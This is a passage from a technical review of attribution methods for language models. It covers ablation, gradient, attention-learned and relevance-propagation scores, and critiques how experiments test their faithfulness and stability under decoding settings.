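5. Fit the function $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$ to the log-odds. The weight $w_i$ is the score of part $i$. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

The conversion to log-odds in step 3 matters because the fitted function is a sum. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.5 with the full context, 0.119 with either one of two sentences removed, and 0.018 with both removed. Removing one sentence lowers the probability by 0.381, so a sum predicts a drop of 0.762 for removing both, but the actual drop is 0.482. Removing either sentence lowers the log-odds by 2, and removing both lowers them by 4, so the effects add up. A long response has a tiny probability, so its log-odds almost equal its log-probability.

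The penalty in step 5 reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas an ordinary regression would need at least 98 measurements to determine 98 weights. If only k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one by one from news articles and Wikipedia pages, few removals changed the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more, so k is often small.

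Unlike a leave-one-out score, a ContextCite weight is the average effect of a sentence when about half the others are missing. Each random context omits about half of the sentences, and with 98 sentences, a draw practically never removes exactly one.

Assuming that effects add up causes errors when tokens carry redundant information. In the case where either token suffices, fitting the target directly and without a penalty gives each token a weight of 0.5, with $b$ = 0.25. The fit predicts 1.25 with both tokens, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with none. The true values are 1, 1 and 0, so every prediction is off by 0.25.

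The weights shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If any one of $m$ copies is enough, removing one matters only when all the others have been removed, which happens in a fraction $1/2^{m-1}$ of the random contexts. With ten copies, each gets a weight of about 0.002, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1, and the penalty may well reduce 0.002 to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of problem and suggest holding back a few random removals to check the fit. The check is sensible but would probably miss the ten copies. A random removal deletes all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average, so a fit that gave every copy zero would pass nearly every time. The fit is also weaker when the parts are single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

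### Linear fits over different neighbourhoods

Gradient and ablation methods have more in common than their recipes suggest. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear function $g$ to the model $f$ near an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on the changed input. The distribution of the changes is the neighbourhood. These are six of the eight methods:

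| Method | Changes to the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise, shrinking towards zero | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Leave-one-out ("occlusion") | One feature set to zero | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Outputs |
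| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, weighted so that the fit gives Shapley values | Outputs |

ContextCite is more recent but belongs with the last two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly LIME with equal weight on every subset.

Leave-one-out is unusual in this list because it has one coefficient for each measurement and so fits them all perfectly. It becomes a linear approximation only when someone adds up its scores to predict the effect of removing several tokens. Pramanik and colleagues' statement that most attribution techniques rely on linear approximations therefore also applies to many ablation methods, but ablation methods fit their line to outputs the model actually produced after a removal.

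Han and colleagues go on to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of allowed explanations, such as all linear functions, and let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

be the largest error of the explanation whose largest error is smallest. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove it, find the input where the explanation is most wrong. By the definition of $d$, the error there is at least $d$. Then take the straight line from $x_0$ to that input as the second neighbourhood.

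The two redundant tokens make the theorem concrete. Write $g(1,0)$ for the prediction when only token 1 is present. Every function that adds up separate effects satisfies

$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0$$

whereas the same combination of the true values is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The four absolute errors must therefore total at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The unpenalised ContextCite fit achieves this minimum by being wrong by 0.25 everywhere. Leave-one-out is exactly right for the full context and for both single removals, and wrong by 1 when both tokens are gone.

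The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is accurate for every kind of change, unless the model is linear, in which case $d$ is zero. It still allows an accurate explanation for one stated kind of change, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may consist of inputs nobody cares about. An analyst should therefore say which removals' effects the scores are supposed to predict.

The choice of perturbation also affects which attribution methods do best in tests. Han and colleagues used several methods to identify unimportant features for a neural network that predicts life expectancy. When the test set those features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the ablation methods did best. When it added random noise instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it did best. A test that deletes tokens will tend to favour methods that approximate the effect of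 deletion.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that explaining a single prediction reveals nothing definite about how the model decides unless one knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. ContextCite's held-out removals can provide some of this knowledge because they test whether effects add up for a typical random removal.

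### Rescoring a response or generating a new one

All the ablation methods described so far can rescore a fixed response, which keeps the decoding settings out of the scores. Other methods generate a new response after each removal and compare it with the original, so sampling randomness affects every comparison.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, do this as follows:

1. Generate a response to the full prompt.
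2. Remove each token in turn, and also some random sets of tokens, and generate a response to every shortened prompt.
3. Compare each new response with the original by the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight.
4. For each token, subtract the average similarity without the token from the average similarity with it, then normalise the scores.

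Step 4 differs from the Shapley formula because it weights every tested subset equally. With three copies of a fact, and a similarity of 1 if any copy remains and 0 otherwise, averaging over all eight subsets gives each copy a score of 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3. If the analyst only removes tokens one at a time, the scores before normalisation add up to zero, regardless of how the tokens affect the output.

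Sampling noise can make an irrelevant token look important. Suppose one-word responses are drawn from the earlier raw distribution over "travel", "golf" and "hiking", and deleting some token leaves that distribution unchanged. Rescoring the original response then gives that token a score of exactly zero. If the analyst instead draws a new word after the deletion, and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected similarity to the original word is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51. The original response has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the token's leave-one-out score averages 1 − 0.51 = 0.49.

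The average also changes with temperature, falling to 0.23 at τ = 0.5 and rising to 0.61 at τ = 2, although the token has no effect at any temperature. Repeating the deletion many times does not remove this bias. The analyst would also need to sample new responses to the full prompt and see how much they differ from one another. TokenSHAP subtracts one average from another, which cancels some of the bias because both averages come mostly from new responses, but the noise remains.

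Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but makes the score coarse, because the output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Removing a token that lowers the probability of "travel" from 0.95 to 0.55 changes nothing in the output, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 may change the whole response.

Naudot and colleagues examine how fresh sampling affects the properties of Shapley values. The scores sum to the total change only because each subset's value is added once and subtracted once, and two independent draws for the same subset don't cancel. Reusing the first response for each subset restores the sum, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. Each stored response is still a single draw, and another run would give different scores that also add up. Naudot and colleagues also list the rule that a token with no effect scores zero as satisfied. This holds if the measured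 values never change when the token is added, which would be a coincidence with fresh samples.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. But random scores, assigned without regard to the words, produced a gap of 0.017, so up to about half of TokenSHAP's gap may come from the test setup.

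Unlike rescoring, generating new responses works with commercial models that return text but no probabilities, and it includes effects that pass through earlier parts of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the analyst deletes the birth year from the document and rescores the second sentence, the first sentence stays in place. The model can still work out the age from it, so the document gets little credit for the age. A newly generated response would probably lose both sentences.

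### What takes the place of a removed token

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The model's response may then change because the context contains a false statement about John, and the score cannot distinguish this effect from the loss of information about Charlie. Deleting single tokens is even more disruptive because it leaves ungrammatical text, which the model rarely receives.

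Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives avoids some of this. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, explain one predicted token at a time:

1. Start with random scores for the context tokens.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words suggested by RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks.
3. Measure the fall Δp in the probability of the target.
4. Raise the scores of all replaced tokens and lower those of the others by the same amount, on a logarithmic scale. If Δp is 0.5, this triples the weight of each replaced token and divides the weight of every other token by three. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
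5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the target is still among the model's top three candidates, and otherwise return to step 2.

Every replaced token in a round gets the same credit, so the method relies on many rounds to separate important tokens from those that happened to be in the same random set. It also averages three runs with different random seeds. Like ContextCite, it gives each token one score and does not score combinations of tokens.

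With a plausible replacement, the score compares the original word with the word RoBERTa predicts in its place. If the surrounding text makes the original easy to guess, RoBERTa may predict the same word or a synonym, and the measured effect will be close to zero even if the model being explained relies on that word.

Zhao and Shan compared RoBERTa's suggestions with random words and with random words of the same part of speech, on six models. With RoBERTa, the procedure stopped after an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model, compared with 1,554 to 2,810 for words of the same part of speech and 3,126 to 4,878 for random words. Their results mainly show that the alternatives were slower, although they describe them as performing poorly. One of their two faithfulness measures is how far the next-token distribution moves when the high-scoring tokens are partly blanked out, and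 random words gave the best scores on it for all six models. The other measure keeps the high-scoring tokens and blanks out the rest, and random words beat RoBERTa on it for four of the six.

Han and colleagues note that none of their eight methods makes general discrete changes, such as swapping one category for another. ReAGent does make such changes when it replaces tokens. Deleting a token, blanking its embedding and substituting another word each define a different neighbourhood, so scores from one may not predict the effects of another.

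### Costs, and predicting ablations from attention

For a context of 98 sentences and one fixed response, the methods need these numbers of model runs:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient score | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| ContextCite | 32 forward |
| Leave-one-out | 99 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{98}$ forward, about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Rescoring gets the probabilities of all tokens in a response from one forward pass, while generating a response takes one pass per token. Leave-one-out on the 18-token Dave prompt therefore takes 19 passes with rescoring, but 475 if the analyst generates a new 25-token response each time. ReAGent needs hundreds of passes for a single target token, not counting RoBERTa's.

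Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost per response by learning to predict ablation effects. Their method, AT2, uses the attention weights that the model computes anyway. For context part $s_i$, let $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer ℓ pays to that part, summed over the part's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

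$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

with one learned coefficient θ per head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each, removing every token with a probability of one half. They did not delete the tokens but blocked attention to them in all layers and heads, which leaves the other tokens where they were. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the tokens left in place correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response.

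Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs 32 passes per response, so AT2 uses less total compute, including training, after a little over 2,000 responses.

AT2 has two linear steps. It sums over attention heads to score each part, then sums those scores to predict the effect of an ablation. Its training target is a correlation, which stays the same if all scores double, so the scores indicate which removals matter more but not how far the log-odds will fall. The attention weights come from one run with every part present. If two sentences state the same fact and the heads attend equally to both, they get the same score, which doesn't show whether the model would use the second sentence if the first were removed.

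## Experiments comparing linear scores with interventions

A linear score estimates the effect of a change, so an analyst can check the score by making that change and running the model again. Researchers have done this for internal activations and for input tokens.

### Attribution patching

Researchers use the name activation patching for replacing an internal component's value with its value on a second prompt, and attribution patching for the linear estimate of the effect. If $n$ is the component's value on the first prompt and $n'$ its value on the second, the estimate is

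$$(n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}$$

Kramár and colleagues tested this estimate on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the first asks which country Barcelona is in, and the second asks the same about Beijing. The target was the log-probability of "Spain", the answer to the first prompt. Each intervention replaced one neuron, or one attention head's query, key, value or output vector, at a single token position.

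They ranked the components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Underestimating an important component can add thousands of passes to this count, because every component ranked above it is patched first, whereas overestimating an unimportant one adds only one.

Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching components in random order and patching random sets of components. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text. Its serious misses came from saturated attention and from direct and indirect effects that cancelled each other. To check for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons whose estimates improved greatly once they disrupted it. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their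 total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain its low estimate. Cancellation mattered less after averaging over many prompt pairs, because it tends to depend on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also estimated how large an effect the ranking might have missed. They patched random sets of the components outside the top 1,024 and, for each component, compared the average effect of the sets that included it with that of the sets that didn't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the missed effects, but it assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

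### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested attribution patching on larger components. They replaced the outputs of whole attention and feedforward blocks, and the running sum, in three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma 2 2B. Their 100 prompt pairs came from templates for sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, Mary gave a ball to", with the two names swapped in the second prompt. The target was the difference between the two names' logits.

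For feedforward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006. Relevance patching, proposed by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, raised it to 0.956. It still multiplies by $n' - n$, but it replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the target backwards through the model and divide it among the inputs at each step. For normalisation, attention and activation functions, the LRP rules amount to freezing part of the computation and differentiating the rest, much as Golden does. Relevance patching takes as many passes as attribution patching.

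Freezing a divisor, or treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose a layer divides the hidden state by its length, and the target is the first entry of the result minus the second. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes the target by −2, from 1 to −1. The ordinary gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −1), so the estimate is −1. With the divisor frozen, the gradient is (1, −1) and the estimate is −2, which is correct because both vectors have the same length. If the replacement were (0, 2), the target would still change by −2, but the frozen estimate would be −3 and the ordinary estimate would happen to be correct.

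Relevance patching improved the correlations most for feedforward outputs and the running sum. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that the rules for attention need more work. As with AT2's training target, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

The difference between the very low correlation for GPT-2 Large and the good results of Kramár and colleagues may be due to the size of the components. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and is an author of both studies, had suggested that it might do worse on whole layers, where a replacement makes a larger change. The choice of target is unlikely to explain the difference. Kramár and colleagues used log-probabilities and pointed out that a logit difference, which is linear in the final logits, might favour attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues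 used a logit difference and still found poor estimates. The estimates seem most useful for finding important neurons and parts of attention heads, and least reliable for whole feedforward layers and the running sum.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the scores to find the parts of Pythia 70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. The parts they scored were features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network had learned. They kept only the highest-scoring features, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. Relevance patching did about as well as ten-step Integrated Gradients, which takes more computation.

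### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

The simplest intervention on input tokens is to remove them one at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to BERT-base, an older 12-layer model that the researchers trained to classify the sentiment of sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). They blocked attention to each token in turn, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with four sets of attribution scores.

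| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers. The other two new methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. AttnLRP passes relevance back through both the attention weights and the value vectors, using a linear approximation of the softmax. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the value vectors.

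On SST, leaving out the approximation of the softmax more than doubled the correlation. This freezes the attention weights and so ignores how attention shifts when a token is removed, but a bad estimate of that shift can apparently be worse than no estimate. You et al. also made the change in one layer at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, the two versions were almost equal, which You et al. suggest is because the features in longer texts are more correlated.

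Even the better version reached only 0.52. The near-zero results for Integrated Gradients should be read with some caution, because You et al. scaled the scores for each example to add up to 1. If they divided by the sum, a negative sum would reverse the sign of every score in that example, which could pull the average correlation towards zero.

AttnLRP can also give the same inputs different scores in two networks that compute the same function. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP splits the credit equally at each multiplication, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Leave-one-out gives the same scores in both networks, because setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

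### Gradients, surrogate models and learned attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their learned attention scores, AT2, with three other methods:

- a gradient score, which adds up the absolute values of the derivatives of the response's log-probability for all tokens in a part of the context;
- the average attention weight over all heads;
- surrogate models, which are linear fits to 32, 64, 128 or 256 random ablations of the example, as in ContextCite.

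The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini to summarise news articles and answer questions about documents, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to answer questions after writing out its reasoning. In the reasoning tests, the scored parts included this written reasoning. Each dataset supplied 400 examples, and the models used greedy decoding.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. They also removed random sets of parts, added up the scores of the parts that remained, and measured the rank correlation between these sums and the response's probabilities.

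AT2 consistently did better than the gradient score and average attention, and about as well as surrogate models with many ablations. It also took less than an eighth as long as the one backward pass that a gradient score needs. Training it on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

Surrogate models and AT2 are also linear, so these results don't count against linear scores in general. The experiment suggests that sums of scores can predict the effects of removals quite well if the method learns the scores from removals.

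The gradient score was also at a disadvantage because it has no sign. Removing a sentence that makes the response less likely should raise the response's probability, but the sentence still gets a positive gradient score, so the sum of scores predicts a fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not include gradient × input, which has a sign. Gradients can do well when the task is only to find the most important passage, as in the QuoteSum deletion test by Ding and colleagues.

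Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve answers. On 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Answers improved, and they improved more with AT2 than with a surrogate model with 32 ablations. This test adds useful evidence because it compares the new answers with the correct ones rather than with the model's original response.

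### How deletion tests favour deletion methods

AT2 is trained on random removals, and one of its two tests measures how well it predicts the effects of random removals. Surrogate models have the same advantage, but gradient scores don't, because they aren't fitted to the effects of removals. Success on such a test is good evidence that a method predicts the effects of removals, but weaker evidence that it predicts the effects of other changes.

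A study of several attribution methods shows how the choice of test can change the ranking. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, included Value Zeroing, which sets the representation of each token to zero and measures the effect. They argue that if a test measured the change in probability under deletion or insertion, this method should in theory be the upper bound, since it measures that effect directly. Their own test removed tokens in steps of 5%, highest scores first, and recorded how often the model's classification flipped. They also ran the test in the other direction, adding the highest-scoring tokens first. These are average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three classification datasets:

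| Method | Flips during deletion (higher is better) | Flips during insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 |

DeepLIFT, which is related to gradient methods, compares activations with those for a reference input. Value Zeroing ranked first on the deletion test, but DeepLIFT and gradient × input did better on the insertion test. With Mistral 7B, plain attention beat Value Zeroing on both tests.

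Methods built on deletion, such as leave-one-out, do not always score best on deletion tests. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively from BERT's input, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two results, where a larger gap is better. On SST, leave-one-out scored 0.78, CP-LRP 0.79 and AttnLRP 0.83. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14, CP-LRP 6.75 and AttnLRP 6.36.

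This test removes many tokens together, while leave-one-out removes them one at a time and can miss redundant ones. If a review calls a film "dull" in three places, all three could score close to zero and stay in the text until late in the test. The advantage therefore depends on whether the test and the method remove tokens in the same way, including how many at once.

### Controlling how much text remains

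Another problem arises when the scores determine how much of the text a test removes, as in the two faithfulness measures that Zhao and Shan used to test ReAGent. The first keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It gives a better result when the next-token distribution changes less. The second uses that probability for replacing the embedding instead, and gives a better result when the distribution changes more.

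A method with high scores overall keeps more text under the first measure and removes more under the second. Huang and Chan demonstrated the effect on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Score for keeping tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient length | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
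| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, multiplies gradients by value vectors and a measure of attention. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM because they kept far more of the review.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise each method's scores $s_i$ to a power α, chosen so that all methods have the same average:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

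Here $m$ is the number of tokens and π is the share of tokens that the test should keep on average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and stay in the same order. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each value, and reports the area under the resulting curve.

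With this control, a method can no longer win by keeping more words on average. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets, with higher numbers better in both columns:

| Method | Keeping tokens | Removing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient length | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
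| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Gradient methods clearly beat random scores when the test keeps high-scoring tokens. When it removes them, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input do slightly worse than random scores. This may be because a gradient method finds enough evidence to support the prediction but misses other evidence that could replace it. The amount of text kept still matters after the correction. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the model needs more context or the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

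Grad-ELLM also had the best average for removal on the two smaller models, but its lead is less convincing because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it combines, from 1 to 32, to get the best result for each dataset and model. On one of the smaller models, the lead also depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Its average over the other four datasets is worse than those of attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT.

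The control addresses the objection about the amount of text but not the one about deletion, because the test still replaces embeddings with zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that this may produce inputs unlike natural text. The control also equalises only the expected number of tokens kept. At π = 0.5, one method might always keep the same half of the text, while another keeps each token with probability 0.5.

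In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the original text, so removing a token changed the information passed from it but not how attention was distributed. DeepLIFT, gradient × input and gradient length then took the top three places for keeping tokens on both smaller models. Linear estimates seem to work better when attention stays the same, which fits the results for attribution patching and CP-LRP, where changes in attention also caused large errors.

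### Comparing scores with a known source

Researchers can test attribution without deleting anything by hiding the answer in irrelevant text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, placed a sentence with an invented password inside a long passage and asked Llama 2 7B for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured what share of the total attribution went to the system instructions, the password sentence and the question, treating everything else as irrelevant.

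All the existing methods they tested, including two gradient scores and AT2, gave more than half of the total score to the irrelevant text, even in the shortest contexts. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to a baseline that gives every token the same score. AT2 therefore did poorly on this test despite its good results on deletion tests. In an example with about 1,000 tokens, it gave substantial scores to punctuation and common words in the irrelevant passage.

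The test has its own bias, because a long passage can receive a large share of the attribution even if each of its tokens scores very little. If 100 relevant tokens score 20 each and 3,900 irrelevant ones score 1 each, the relevant tokens get only 34% of the total, although each one ranks above every irrelevant token. A method could also get a perfect result by giving its entire score to the question and none to the password.

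## Experiments that change the decoding settings

The claim that gradient, similarity and ablation scores vary markedly with decoding settings rests on two sweeps by Pramanik and colleagues, who compared nine existing methods with HETA. They attribute HETA's steadier results to how it computes scores.

### How HETA scores a token

HETA gives context token $i$ the score

$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

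The gate $M_i$ estimates how much information from token $i$ can reach the target position through attention. HETA combines the attention weights across layers, multiplies the result by the size of the vector that token $i$ passes on, and scales the gates so that they add up to 1. For the curvature term $S_i$, HETA uses random signs to estimate the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without token $i$ masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5.

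$S_i$ and $I_i$ have different units, so equal weights don't give them equal influence. If all embeddings were ten times as large and the first layer divided them by ten, the model would give the same outputs, so the KL divergence would stay the same, but every $S_i$ would shrink to a hundredth of its size.

The gate can also outweigh both terms. In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C at τ = 1, $S_i$ is 0.185 for token 1 and 1.311 for token 2, and the KL divergences are 0.106 and 1.402. With gates of 0.95 and 0.05, token 1 scores 0.138 and token 2 scores 0.068, so token 1 ranks first even though masking it changes the distribution far less than masking token 2.

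For a fixed text and target token, the formulas for HETA, Integrated Gradients and hidden-state matching contain no decoding settings. Their scores should therefore stay the same in a sweep that rescores the same text under different decoding settings.

### The sweep

Pramanik and colleagues used temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, top-p values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, top-k values of 20, 50 and 100, and repetition penalties of 1.0 and 1.2. These make 54 combinations, or 162 runs with three random seeds. For each method and model, they report the largest relative change in three quality metrics. Soft-NC, which blanks out high-scoring tokens, and Soft-NS, which keeps them, are the two metrics that Zhao and Shan used. The third, DSA (Dependent Sentence Attribution), measures how much of the attribution goes to a relevant passage instead of an irrelevant one.

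These are the largest changes, in per cent, for HETA and one method of each older kind:

| Model | Metric | HETA | Integrated Gradients | Hidden-state matching | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Soft-NC | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| | Soft-NS | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| | DSA | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Soft-NC | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| | Soft-NS | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
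| | DSA | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3 14B | Soft-NC | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| | Soft-NS | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| | DSA | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Soft-NC | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| | Soft-NS | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| | DSA | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

HETA's metrics change by less than 1% in every case, while those of the nine baselines change by 2.1% to 5.2%. Ablation is no steadier than the other two approaches. ContextCite's metrics change more than those of hidden-state matching in all 12 rows and more than those of Integrated Gradients in 10. But ReAGent, which also works by replacing tokens, is the steadiest baseline, with an average change of 2.7%, so the type of method doesn't predict how much the metrics change.

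The baselines' stability ranking also depends on the decoding settings. In a smaller sweep, Pramanik and colleagues compared greedy decoding, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8, and reported the average change. It was 2.9% for ContextCite, 3.1% for hidden-state matching and 3.4% for Integrated Gradients. Attention Rollout, which never exceeded 4.0% in the main sweep, was the least steady, at 4.2%. Its average could exceed that earlier maximum because the smaller sweep included settings outside the main grid, such as greedy decoding.

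### Changes in a metric are not changes in scores

The sweep measures quality metrics, not token scores, so a steady metric is weak evidence that the scores are steady. If a method moved all its attribution from one relevant word to another, its DSA would stay the same, but a user would see a different explanation.

Relative changes also look smaller when the metric is large. Pramanik and colleagues don't specify which datasets they used for the Soft-NC and Soft-NS parts of the sweep. Suppose the percentages apply to their results for GPT-J on LongRA, a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The absolute changes in Soft-NC would then be:

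| Method | Soft-NC | Largest relative change | Largest absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.8% | 0.082 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 3.2% | 0.060 |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.05 | 2.6% | 0.053 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 3.0% | 0.043 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 2.4% | 0.040 |

HETA has the smallest relative change but the largest absolute change. Its relative stability depends on its Soft-NC score being five to seven times as high as those of the other methods. HETA's lead is much smaller on other tests. On a standard deletion measure for the same model and dataset, HETA scores 0.60, ReAGent 0.57 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. Huang and Chan's objection about the amount of text kept also applies here.

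Percentage changes are very hard to interpret when the metric is close to zero. The backward version of TDD has Soft-NC values of −0.02, 0.01 and −0.02 on the three benchmark datasets with Llama. Its largest change in the sweep is 3.1%, and 3.1% of 0.02 is 0.0006. For the benchmark results, Pramanik and colleagues give only an upper limit of 0.06 for the standard deviation between runs, which is a hundred times that change. The actual variation would have to be far below that limit for 162 runs to stay within 0.0006 of each other.

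A more basic problem with DSA is that HETA's reported values, which range from 4.25 to 5.10, are too high for the metric as described. Each of the 2,000 test paragraphs joins part of an unrelated story to a passage that answers a science question. DSA is the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the attribution on the story. According to Pramanik and colleagues, the scores for each paragraph add up to 1. HETA's scores cannot be negative, so its DSA must lie between −1 and 1. An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same normalisation and values, so the discrepancy did not arise during final editing.

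A method that allows negative scores could exceed 1, for example with 3 on the science passage and −2 on the story, but HETA could not. If the reported values are the true ones multiplied by a constant, the percentages in the sweep are still correct, but some other difference in the calculation could make them wrong.

### What could have changed between settings

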